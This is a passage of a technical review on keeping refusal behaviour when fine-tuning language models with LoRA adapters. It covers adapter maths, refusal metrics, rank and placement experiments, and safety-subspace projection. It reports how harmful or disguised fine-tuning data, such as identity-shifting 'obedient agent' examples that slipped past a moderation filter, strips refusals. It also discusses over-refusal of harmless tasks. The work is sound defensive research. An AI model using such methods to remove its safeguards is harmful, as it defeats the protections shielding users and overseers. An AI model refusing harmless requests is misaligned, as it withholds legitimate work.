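# Keeping refusal behavior when fine-tuning with low-rank adapters: placement, rank and safety-subspace projection

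## How adapters work and what retaining refusal means

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Before releasing a model as an assistant, developers usually train it to follow instructions and to decline requests for help with things like malware or fraud. Companies and researchers often then fine-tune the assistant for their own task, such as summarising dialogues or solving maths problems, by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. Training an adapter, a small set of added weights, leaves the original weights unchanged and needs fewer computing resources. Most of the research on this subject uses an adapter method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

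Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. For example, a model trained on arithmetic may get better at arithmetic but also become more likely to explain how to launder money. The size of this effect depends on the training data, where the adapter sits, how large it is and how heavily it is trained. Some researchers try to limit this effect by finding directions in the model's weights or activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) that seem linked to safety, then using those directions to adjust the adapter.

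### The matrices inside a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023 and much of this research still uses, has 32 layers. Each token passes through the stack as a vector, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers, and each layer adds to that vector in two steps.

Attention lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. The query matrix computes a query for the token, and the key matrix computes a key for each earlier token. The better the query matches a key, the more the token draws from that earlier token. The value matrix computes the content it draws, and the output matrix maps the gathered content back into the token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Its up matrix expands the vector, its gate matrix computes factors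 that strengthen or suppress each entry of the expanded vector, and its down matrix compresses the result to the original length. Any of these seven matrices in each layer can receive an adapter. Older models such as GPT-3 have no gate matrix, which is why the original LoRA paper counts six.

### The low-rank update

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess: the change in weights that a new task requires may be much simpler than the weights themselves. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. For an input x the layer then computes

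h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

so the weights in effect are W + (α/r)BA. The inner dimension r is the rank. It caps how many independent directions the update can have. The constant α (alpha) sets the update's size. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before, including in what it refuses. If both matrices started at zero, neither would change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. With A random, B changes at the first step and A from the second.

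*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) lists both α/r and α/√r as typical multipliers for the low-rank update. With α at 16, raising the rank from 8 to 64 cuts α/r from 2 to 0.25, but α/√r only from about 5.7 to 2. An experiment that varies the rank and holds α fixed therefore also varies the multiplier on the update.

After training, a developer can merge the adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original. The developer can recover W by subtracting the same product, or can detach the adapter if it was kept separate. Detaching it restores the original refusals but also removes the new skill.

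A low-rank adapter has far fewer trainable weights than the matrix it modifies. The query matrix in Llama-2-7B is 4096 by 4096, so it has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter on it has 4096 × 8 weights in B and 8 × 4096 in A, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. Adapters on the query and value matrices of all 32 layers have 4,194,304 weights in total, in a model of nearly 7 billion. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used this configuration on the chat version of the model. Rank-8 adapters on all seven matrices in each layer would have about 20 million weights, since the MLP matrices are larger, so the number of trainable weights depends on which matrices are adapted as well as on the rank.

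Training only a small number of weights does not guarantee a small change in behavior. On several standard benchmarks, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to match or beat full fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the trainable weights. Training that few weights may also be enough to remove a behavior the model already had, such as refusal.

### Singular values and projections

The geometric methods rely on two operations from linear algebra. The first, singular value decomposition, splits a matrix M into a sum of simple pieces:

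M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of an input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. By convention, the largest singular value comes first.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and its singular directions are the two diagonals of the plane. Keeping only the part with singular value 3 gives a matrix with 1.5 in every position, which is the closest rank-one approximation to the original. The rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values, so a rank-8 adapter has at most eight, even if the matrix it adapts has 4,096.

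Orthogonal projection, the other operation, splits a vector into the part inside a chosen subspace and the part outside it. Let the subspace be the line through (1, 1), the leading direction of the example. The projection matrix P for this line has ½ in every position. Multiplying the vector (3, 1) by P gives (2, 2), the part inside. The remainder, (1, −1), is the part outside, and it is at right angles to the part inside. For a subspace spanned by the linearly independent columns of a matrix S, the projection matrix is P = S(SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ, and multiplying by I − P gives the part outside, where I is the identity matrix.

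Suppose that (3, 1) is an update to a model's weights and that we believe the line through the origin and (1, 1) carries safety. The update is the sum of (2, 2), which lies along the line, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. If movement along the line makes the model safer, we should keep (2, 2). If any movement along the line disturbs a mechanism that already works, we should keep (1, −1). Safe LoRA keeps the part inside the subspace, which it builds from the difference between an aligned model and its base model. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the part outside. It finds the directions that a layer's inputs occupy when the model reads harmful prompts, then restricts the adapter so that its output on those inputs is close to zero. "Projecting onto the safety subspace" and "projecting away from it" are therefore opposite operations, and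 each depends on a claim about what the subspace contains.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks. Researchers most often summarize refusal behavior with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from research on attacks, but researchers also report ASR after ordinary fine-tuning, which involves no attack. The simplest way to tell answers from refusals is to check each response against a list of phrases. Hsu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains no keyword that signals a refusal.

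The harmfulness rate is the share of responses whose content a safety classifier marks as harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gathered 330 harmful instructions from earlier collections of test prompts and the output of language models, and sorted them into 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and their harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5, meaning the model carried out the request without deviation. A response that contains plainly prohibited content but falls short of what the user wanted scores 4 and does not count toward the rate. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) instead use the share of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flags as unsafe.

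ASR and harmfulness scores can disagree about a single response. Suppose a model gives working instructions for attacking a website and adds that such attacks are illegal. A keyword list that includes the word "illegal" will count the response as a refusal, while a content classifier will probably label it harmful. An ASR means little without the name of its judge, because judges disagree often enough to change a study's conclusion.

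A model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero on both figures, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones ("How do I kill a Python process?"), needs its own test. The widely used XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming wording and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, treat refusing too little and refusing too much as two forms of drift from the original safety policy.

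Zhang and colleagues write the goal as a constrained optimization that minimizes the loss on the new task while keeping the new model's output within a small distance ε of the old model's on every harmful prompt. Retaining refusal is therefore judged against the starting model, including whatever that model already got wrong. A fine-tuned model with an ASR of 10% has lost a good deal of its refusal behavior if it started at 0%, but none if it started at 10%. Because the condition covers only harmful prompts, a model could satisfy it and still begin to refuse harmless ones. A fuller definition must also require unchanged behavior on harmless prompts.

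### The finding that started the research

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the user means no harm. They trained two chat models for one epoch, a single pass through the data, on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, a similar dataset, caused somewhat smaller rises. Training Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images, raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%. These Llama-2 runs used full fine-tuning. A LoRA run on Alpaca reached 25.2%, but it used five times the learning rate and much smaller batches, so the comparison doesn't show whether LoRA is worse.

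Two details qualify the result. The team had first removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca, which left little in the data to preserve refusals. The size of the loss also depended on the test. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the Llama-2 model trained on Alpaca had an ASR of only 5.2% when scored by a keyword judge.

Harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusal in newer models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models with LoRA and found that safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and recovered later. After five epochs, both 8-billion-parameter models produced about as many harmful responses as before fine-tuning. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained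 on GSM8K. The results may differ partly because Vishnubhotla and colleagues averaged their figures over four LoRA configurations, which could hide one that did badly.

### Three kinds of training data

Papers on "safe fine-tuning" often report results from quite different kinds of data side by side.

Harmless task data, such as Alpaca or GSM8K, has no bad examples for a content filter to remove, and its owner only wants the model to learn the task. Any loss of refusal from training on it is a side effect.

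Contaminated task data contains some harmful requests with compliant answers, included by accident or by an attacker. Hsu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples, and also trained on the 100 harmful examples alone, which is an outright attack. Harmful examples do far more damage than harmless data. Qi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 100 of them raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 80%, and that ten were enough to raise it to 50%. A defense against contaminated data has to stop the model from learning part of what it sees, while a defense for harmless data has to let it learn everything and still keep the refusals, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

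The text of a fine-tuning dataset does not always reveal whether it is an attack. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent and carries out innocent requests, such as one for a pasta recipe. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 87.3%. Results from such data belong with the attacks because the examples were written to remove refusals.

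A developer may use refusal data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals, to train a safety adapter meant to add or restore safety. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, does its safety training with LoRA at rank 8 and alpha 32. Even if an adapter this small can teach a model to refuse when refusal is the training task, an adapter of the same rank trained on contracts or maths may still weaken the model's existing refusals.

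Developers can also mix refusals into a task adapter's training data. Qi and colleagues tested this approach on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model's harmfulness rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone. With safety examples added to Alpaca, the rate after training was 21.8% for 250 examples, 19.7% for 500, and 22.1% for 1,000, which is still about four times the original rate.

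## Adapter or full fine-tuning: which forgets refusal less

Whether LoRA preserves refusals better than full fine-tuning depends on the training data. It gave no useful protection when researchers trained a model on harmful examples, and the studies below leave the question open for harmless data. LoRA can change each matrix in at most r directions, so we might expect it to disturb less of what the model already does. Experiments mostly support this for general abilities such as commonsense reasoning. When the training data consists of refusals, LoRA preserves a model's reasoning better than full fine-tuning does, but this result doesn't show whether it also preserves refusals better.

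### General forgetting

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on maths. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on all seven matrices in each layer, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests that have little to do with code or maths: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (identifying what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science questions).

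When trained on code, models forgot much more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. After training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on the three tests, against 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64. But the rank-64 model had also learned less. It solved 41.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, after four epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. A model that changes less usually forgets less, so this comparison alone doesn't favor LoRA. The result at rank 256 is more informative because LoRA matched full fine-tuning, solving 49.8% of the problems, and still forgot less.

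The advantage nearly disappeared on maths. After 16 epochs, LoRA at rank 256 averaged 0.567 on the three tests and full fine-tuning averaged 0.559. Full fine-tuning learned faster, solving 64.1% of GSM8K problems after two epochs, while LoRA peaked at 63.4% after eight. Since forgetting tends to worsen with longer training, a developer who stops once the model has learned the task could do at least as well with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on code, and full fine-tuning the better one on maths.

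Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six text-classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy. They then measured how much worse each model had become at predicting missing words in a sample of its original training text. LoRA forgot less on every task, so its advantage isn't only a side effect of learning less. But when they raised the learning rate far enough, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, with no gain in task accuracy.

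### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues explain this forgetting by comparing the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after training. After full fine-tuning, each leading singular direction closely resembles one the matrix already had, but after LoRA, some resemble none of the old ones, and the paper calls these new directions intruder dimensions.

The definition uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold ε.

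Such a vector can exist even though the original singular vectors span the whole space, because it can combine many of them in small amounts. A vector spread evenly over all 4,096 axes of a 4,096-dimensional space has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each. Such vectors are harder to find in a plane, where every direction has a similarity of at least 0.71 (ignoring sign) to one of two perpendicular axes.

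Shuttleworth and colleagues checked the ten leading singular vectors of each matrix in Llama-2-7B and found intruders after LoRA training at ranks up to 256, but almost never after full fine-tuning. A rank-2048 adapter trained on maths had none, and its weights looked much like those from full fine-tuning. This suggests that intruders come partly from the low rank itself. An adapter with few directions has to make a large change in each one, whereas full fine-tuning can make many small adjustments to existing directions.

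Models with more intruders tend to forget more. Across RoBERTa runs at rank 8 with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on the original training text was 0.97. The number of intruders had no significant relationship with accuracy on the new task. Higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, which fits the cases where LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning.

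A correlation could still arise because heavy training causes both intruders and forgetting, so the team changed the intruders directly. In each fine-tuned matrix, they found the intruder with the largest singular value σ and multiplied that value by a number λ between 0 and 1. The new matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where u and v are the intruder's singular vectors. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder completely. For Llama-2-7B trained on maths at rank 256, a λ of 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. For RoBERTa trained to recognize duplicate questions, a λ of 0.7 also undid about a third, with no loss of accuracy. As a control, the team shrank original singular directions of similar size, and forgetting increased. The benefit therefore came from shrinking intruders in particular, and the new task didn't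 need them at full strength.

Intruder dimensions also build up when a developer merges one adapter after another. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter before starting the next, LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks did worst. A developer can avoid this buildup by keeping a separate adapter for each task.

Neither study measures refusal. Biderman and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had not trained to refuse, and RoBERTa doesn't write answers to requests. General ability is also a poor stand-in for refusal, because a model can improve in general ability while losing most of its refusal behavior. When Hsu and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, its score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality scored from 1 to 10, rose from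 5.18 to 5.85, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7.27% to 94.85%.

### Harmful data

Hsu and colleagues also compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained the model on the same 100 harmful examples, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The harmfulness scores below are GPT-4's average marks, from 1 (safest) to 5, on the 330 harmful prompts from Qi and colleagues, rather than harmfulness rates.

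| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness score | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.058 | 3.03% | 6.31 |
| LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76% | 4.54 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.71 | 95.45% | 4.325 |

The two ASRs correspond to 316 and 315 answered prompts out of 330, so LoRA did worse by one prompt. Full fine-tuning has a slightly worse harmfulness score. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.1, but its own figures put it at 0.05. Either way, LoRA provided no useful protection, even though it trained about 4 million weights and full fine-tuning trained nearly 7 billion.

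This experiment can't show whether LoRA slows the damage. Both models ended up answering almost every harmful prompt, which would hide any difference that existed earlier in training or that would appear with only five or ten harmful examples. The two methods also may not have fitted the data equally well, because they used the same learning rate and often work best at different ones. A better test would save both models at several points during training and compare their ASR at each one.

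Some models are harder to break with LoRA, but that does not make LoRA a defense. Hsu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed a higher learning rate than Llama-2 (0.001 instead of 0.00005) before LoRA removed its refusals. With that setting, its attack success rate was close to Llama-2's. An attacker who controls the training settings can make the same change.

Mixing the harmful examples with ordinary data reduced the damage. With 1,000 dialogue summaries added to the same 100 harmful examples, LoRA raised the ASR to 45.45% for Llama-2 and 20.61% for Llama-3. Training on the summaries alone gave 9.70% and 7.27%. Hsu and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning on the mixture, so these runs don't show whether LoRA is less affected by the harmful examples than full fine-tuning is.

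### Harmless data

The evidence comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning is weakest for harmless data, which is what most developers have. Qi and colleagues ran both methods on Alpaca but used different learning rates and batch sizes, so their results don't show which method preserves refusal better.

The LoRA-only runs by Hsu and colleagues show how much results can vary with the same method. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries raised its ASR from 3.03% to 9.70% and its score for matching the reference summaries from 34% to about 50%. Training it on Alpaca raised its ASR to 86.67%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca raised the ASR by only about 3 percentage points at an appropriate learning rate. A higher learning rate weakened its safety more but also badly damaged its usefulness, so a developer checking answer quality would probably reject that model.

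The 86.67% ASR comes from checking responses against a list of refusal phrases, and the same model's average harmfulness score was only 2.25 out of 5. Many of its responses must therefore have avoided those phrases without giving much harmful help. Fine-tuning on Alpaca clearly changed how the model responds to harmful prompts, but the ASR makes the change look more dangerous than the harmfulness score does.

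A larger study of harmless data compares LoRA with other cheap methods. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four instruction-following models of 7 to 8 billion weights, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They used four methods:

- LoRA, at rank 4 with α at 16, which were the most common settings among adapters on Hugging Face, a public repository of models.
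- IA3, which trains vectors that rescale the keys, the values and the activations inside the MLP.
- Prompt-Tuning, which leaves every weight unchanged and trains a few vectors that it places before the user's prompt, as if they were extra tokens.
- P-Tuning, a variant of Prompt-Tuning that places its trainable vectors in a learned template.

The main training data came from two cleaned sets of conversations, with about 20,800 examples from each. The team varied the training objective, learning rate and number of epochs, and repeated each run three times. They discarded models that had broken down or could no longer hold a coherent conversation, which left 235 to test. They gave each model the 330 harmful prompts from Qi and colleagues, and their safety score is the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's safety classifier, marks as safe.

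Across all 235 models, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The average conceals large differences between methods. In a check on one of the datasets, Taraghi and colleagues had both Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4.1 judge the same responses:

| Method | Unsafe responses, Llama Guard 2 | Unsafe responses, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 13.8% | 15.8% |
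| IA3 | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Prompt-Tuning | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| P-Tuning | 34.1% | 32.5% |

The methods rank in the same order under each judge, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single classifier. Llama Guard 2 marked an average of 18.7% of the four models' responses as unsafe before fine-tuning, and a smaller share after fine-tuning with LoRA.

That improvement is weak evidence that LoRA retains refusals, because the average includes Mistral, which had few refusals to retain. Mistral gave safe responses to only 55% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, compared with 94% for Llama and 92% for Gemma. LoRA and IA3 often made Mistral safer, which means it gained refusals during training, and in the average these gains can offset losses in a model that started out safe. Llama changed little under any method. Gemma's safety score fell significantly when averaged over the methods, but it stayed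 close to its starting level with LoRA and IA3.

The paper's summary also overstates the evidence for LoRA. It reports statistically significant gains in safety for both LoRA and IA3, but the test of LoRA against the original models gave a p-value of 0.0587, just above the paper's cutoff of 0.05. LoRA did significantly better than P-Tuning, but not significantly better than Prompt-Tuning. P-Tuning was very sensitive to the number of trainable vectors. With 20, it was the worst method and safety fell by 15.3 points, but with 50, safety rose by an average of 2.3 points, slightly more than with IA3 in the same set of tests.

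Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a narrow dataset of 20,000 programming exercises, using the lower of their two learning rates. Overall safety fell significantly compared with the original models, by about as much as in the matching conversation runs. Models trained with LoRA and IA3 again usually stayed closer to their original safety level than those trained with the two prompt-based methods.

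For a developer who has ruled out full fine-tuning because of its cost, this study is a reason to prefer LoRA or IA3 to the prompt-based methods. It has no full fine-tuning runs, so it doesn't show whether LoRA retains more refusals than full fine-tuning. None of Qi et al., Hsu et al. and Taraghi et al. compared refusal after LoRA with refusal after full fine-tuning at the same task accuracy.

A team could make this comparison with existing methods. It could train an aligned model on harmless data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, try several learning rates for each, and save checkpoints throughout. It could then plot refusal against task accuracy, as Biderman and colleagues plotted general forgetting against learning, to see which method keeps more refusals at the accuracy the developer needs. The results on general forgetting make a modest advantage for LoRA plausible at moderate learning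 rates, but they are too weak to replace testing the finished model.

### Refusal data

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA to add refusals to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Training a model to reason this way often weakens its refusals, so developers may add safety training afterwards. But this can make the model worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the "safety tax".

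The experiment used three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. DeepSeek had made them by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The training data paired harmful requests with a one-sentence thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained each model with full fine-tuning for 5 epochs and with LoRA for 10, at the same learning rate. The main LoRA runs used rank 1 and placed adapters only on the MLP matrices.

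After every epoch, they measured safety and reasoning. For safety, they gave the model 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. For reasoning, they used problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, difficult science questions and two sets of programming tasks. The model answered each reasoning problem eight times, and its score was the average share of correct answers.

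Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning, while LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The pattern held for all three models and on a second safety benchmark, with small exceptions. For example, LoRA slightly reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's coding ability and slightly improved the 7-billion-parameter model's results across the reasoning tests.

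Two details of the setup affect how much of the gap we should attribute to the low rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not tune the learning rate separately for each method, so a gentler version of full fine-tuning might have preserved more reasoning. Some of the loss in coding was also due to over-refusal. The standard coding test begins the model's response with a sentence announcing a solution, which pushes the model to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence partly because it hid that the fully fine-tuned model would often refuse without it. Refusing a harmless programming task scores zero, even if the model could have written the program.

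Their explanation is that refusal is simple to learn and that full fine-tuning changes far more than it needs to. They measured the change to each weight matrix by its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the matrix. A matrix with singular values of 3 and 1 has a stable rank of (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1, because one direction dominates. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the change from full fine-tuning had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. LoRA at rank 1 produced similar safety with one direction per adapted matrix.

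Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against applying this result to the fine-tuning of an already aligned model. Their experiment teaches a model to refuse while trying to preserve its existing reasoning ability, whereas training a task adapter puts existing refusal behavior at risk.

Their mathematical model shows why swapping the roles matters. It treats each task as a linear map and assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, an assumption that a later section examines. While the model trains on the new task, its inputs contain a little random noise along the old task's directions. Any weight that remains in those directions turns the noise into error, so full fine-tuning, if it runs until the loss stops falling, erases the old task. LoRA can change only r directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the best update uses them to fit the new task first, and any directions left over erase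 the strongest parts of the old one. If the new task needs r₀ directions and r is at least that large, then

loss on the old task ≤ C × (r − r₀)/d

plus a negligible term. Here d is the stable rank of the old task, and C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. If reasoning has a d of 100, one unnecessary direction costs at most about 1% of C. In a simulation where d was about 118, a wide range of ranks worked well for both tasks. When d was 1.2, no rank did.

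When refusal is the old task, d may be close to 1, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue from earlier research that refusal may depend on only one or a few directions. If so, under the formula, a single unnecessary direction can erase refusal completely. A rank no larger than r₀ would avoid the problem in this model, but a rank below r₀ would leave the new task only partly learned, and nobody knows r₀ in advance for a real task such as writing code. Depending on so few directions makes refusal easy to add with a small adapter, but could also make it easy to remove with one.

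This prediction comes from a simple linear model, and real fine-tuning usually stops long before it has erased everything the new data doesn't use. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested a related prediction, that LoRA should lose its advantage when the ability being preserved is simpler than reasoning. They gave refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which lacks long-form reasoning, and measured its ability to follow instructions on three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. The result fits the theory, but it comes from one small model, and the claim that following instructions is simpler than reasoning is based on intuition.

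## Placing the adapter: attention layers, MLP layers and depth

Before training, a developer has to choose which weight matrices receive an adapter. The evidence favors the MLP layers for a safety adapter, but it is much more limited for a task adapter and doesn't show that any placement reliably preserves refusals.

### What a fair comparison has to match

A developer can choose which type of module to adapt (attention or MLP), which matrices within it, and which range of layers. When two placements are compared at the same rank, one has more trainable weights than the other because the matrices differ in size.

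An adapter of rank r on a matrix with d rows and k columns has r(d + k) weights. In Llama-2-7B, each of the four attention matrices is 4,096 by 4,096, so its adapter has 8,192r weights, and the four together have 32,768r per layer. The three MLP matrices map between vectors of length 4,096 and 11,008, so each adapter has 15,104r weights, and the three together have 45,312r per layer. At equal rank, the MLP adapters therefore have 38% more weights than the attention adapters. Rank 11 on attention gives 360,448 weights per layer and rank 8 on the MLP gives 362,496, which is close enough for a fair comparison.

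The multiplier α/r has to match too, so if α is 16 at rank 8, it should be 22 at rank 11. The matching ranks depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B has smaller key and value matrices and a larger MLP, so rank 8 on its MLP corresponds to about rank 17 on attention.

A good test would compare adapters of equal size, tune the learning rate for each placement, and measure refusals at the same task accuracy, since one adapter may learn the task better than another of the same size.

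### Where to add refusals

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested placements for a rank-1 safety adapter on their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each placement, they kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both safety and reasoning, then compared these best trade-offs across placements.

Adapters on the MLP alone gave about the same trade-off as adapters on both the MLP and attention, so the extra trainable weights in the combined placement brought no clear benefit. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left testing adapters on attention alone for future work. Their result shows that a safety adapter on the MLP can work without one on attention, but an adapter on attention alone might also have worked.

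They also adapted one MLP matrix at a time. The three matrices are the same size, so each adapter had the same number of weights. Adapting the up matrix alone often matched adapting the full MLP and did better on the two coding tests, while adapting the gate or down matrix alone did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't know why. The up and gate matrices both read the token's vector directly, so although this might make it easier for an adapter to respond to signs of harm, it doesn't explain why the up matrix did better than the gate matrix.

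A different kind of experiment also favors the MLP. In *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the weights in a poorly aligned model with the corresponding weights from an aligned chat model of the same family, which requires no training. They measured the defense success rate, the share of 128 harmful AdvBench prompts that received a refusal or another safe response according to both GPT-4o and a keyword list. Higher is better, unlike with the attack success rate (ASR).

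| Model | Before | Attention replaced | Whole MLP replaced | Gate matrices replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.16% | 28.10% | 31.25% | 42.19% |
| Llama-2-13B | 37.50% | 41.00% | 55.47% | 46.09% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B | 82.03% | 83.20% | 92.97% | 87.50% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | 70.31% | 79.90% | 88.28% | 85.16% |
| Redmond-Puffin-13B | 22.66% | 45.26% | 100.00% | 47.66% |

Replacing the MLP gave a higher rate than replacing attention in all five models. But the gap for Llama-2-7B was only about four prompts, and both replacements left that model less safe than it was at the start.

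Size could explain part of the difference, because the MLP matrices in these models hold about twice as many weights as the attention matrices in the same layers. But replacing the gate matrix alone also beat replacing attention in every model, even though the gate matrix holds only about two-thirds as many weights as the four attention matrices together. If the replacements covered the same layers, size alone doesn't explain the MLP's advantage. Luo and colleagues chose the layers with a search over MLP modules, though, which may have favored the MLP.

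Replacing attention also damaged general ability more than replacing the MLP did. Luo and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. For Llama-2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.28 to 5.10 after replacing attention, but only to 4.41 after replacing the MLP. Replacing both produced the highest or joint-highest defense success rates, but raised perplexity to between 12.8 and 20.5 across the five models.

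Among the single MLP matrices, the down matrix gave the smallest benefit in all five models, which agrees with the poor result for down-only safety adapters. The gate and up matrices did about equally well in most of the models, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman found the up matrix clearly better. The up matrix is a reasonable first choice for a small safety adapter, but it isn't established as the best one because the two experiments used different models and methods.

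These replacements transferred only part of the chat model's safety. Llama-2-7B had a defense success rate of 42.19% with the gate matrices from Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 99.21% for the chat model itself. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are base models, so the experiment added refusal behavior rather than restoring what fine-tuning had removed. The results are therefore more relevant to placing a safety adapter than to placing a task adapter.

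### From recognizing harm to refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how models represent harmfulness separately from how they refuse, using 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To measure recognition, Weng and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the vector that attention or the MLP adds in one layer. To measure refusal, they converted the token's running vector h into next-token scores z, as if the model had to respond at that point, and computed

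E(h) = log Σ exp(z of refusing tokens) − log Σ exp(z of complying tokens)

A module's contribution to refusal is E after the module's addition minus E before it. Suppose the refusing tokens have a total probability of 0.1 before the addition and 0.4 after it, while the complying tokens go from 0.4 to 0.1. E then rises from about −1.4 to 1.4, so the module contributes about 2.8. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a module that raises E by the same amount on every prompt scores zero.

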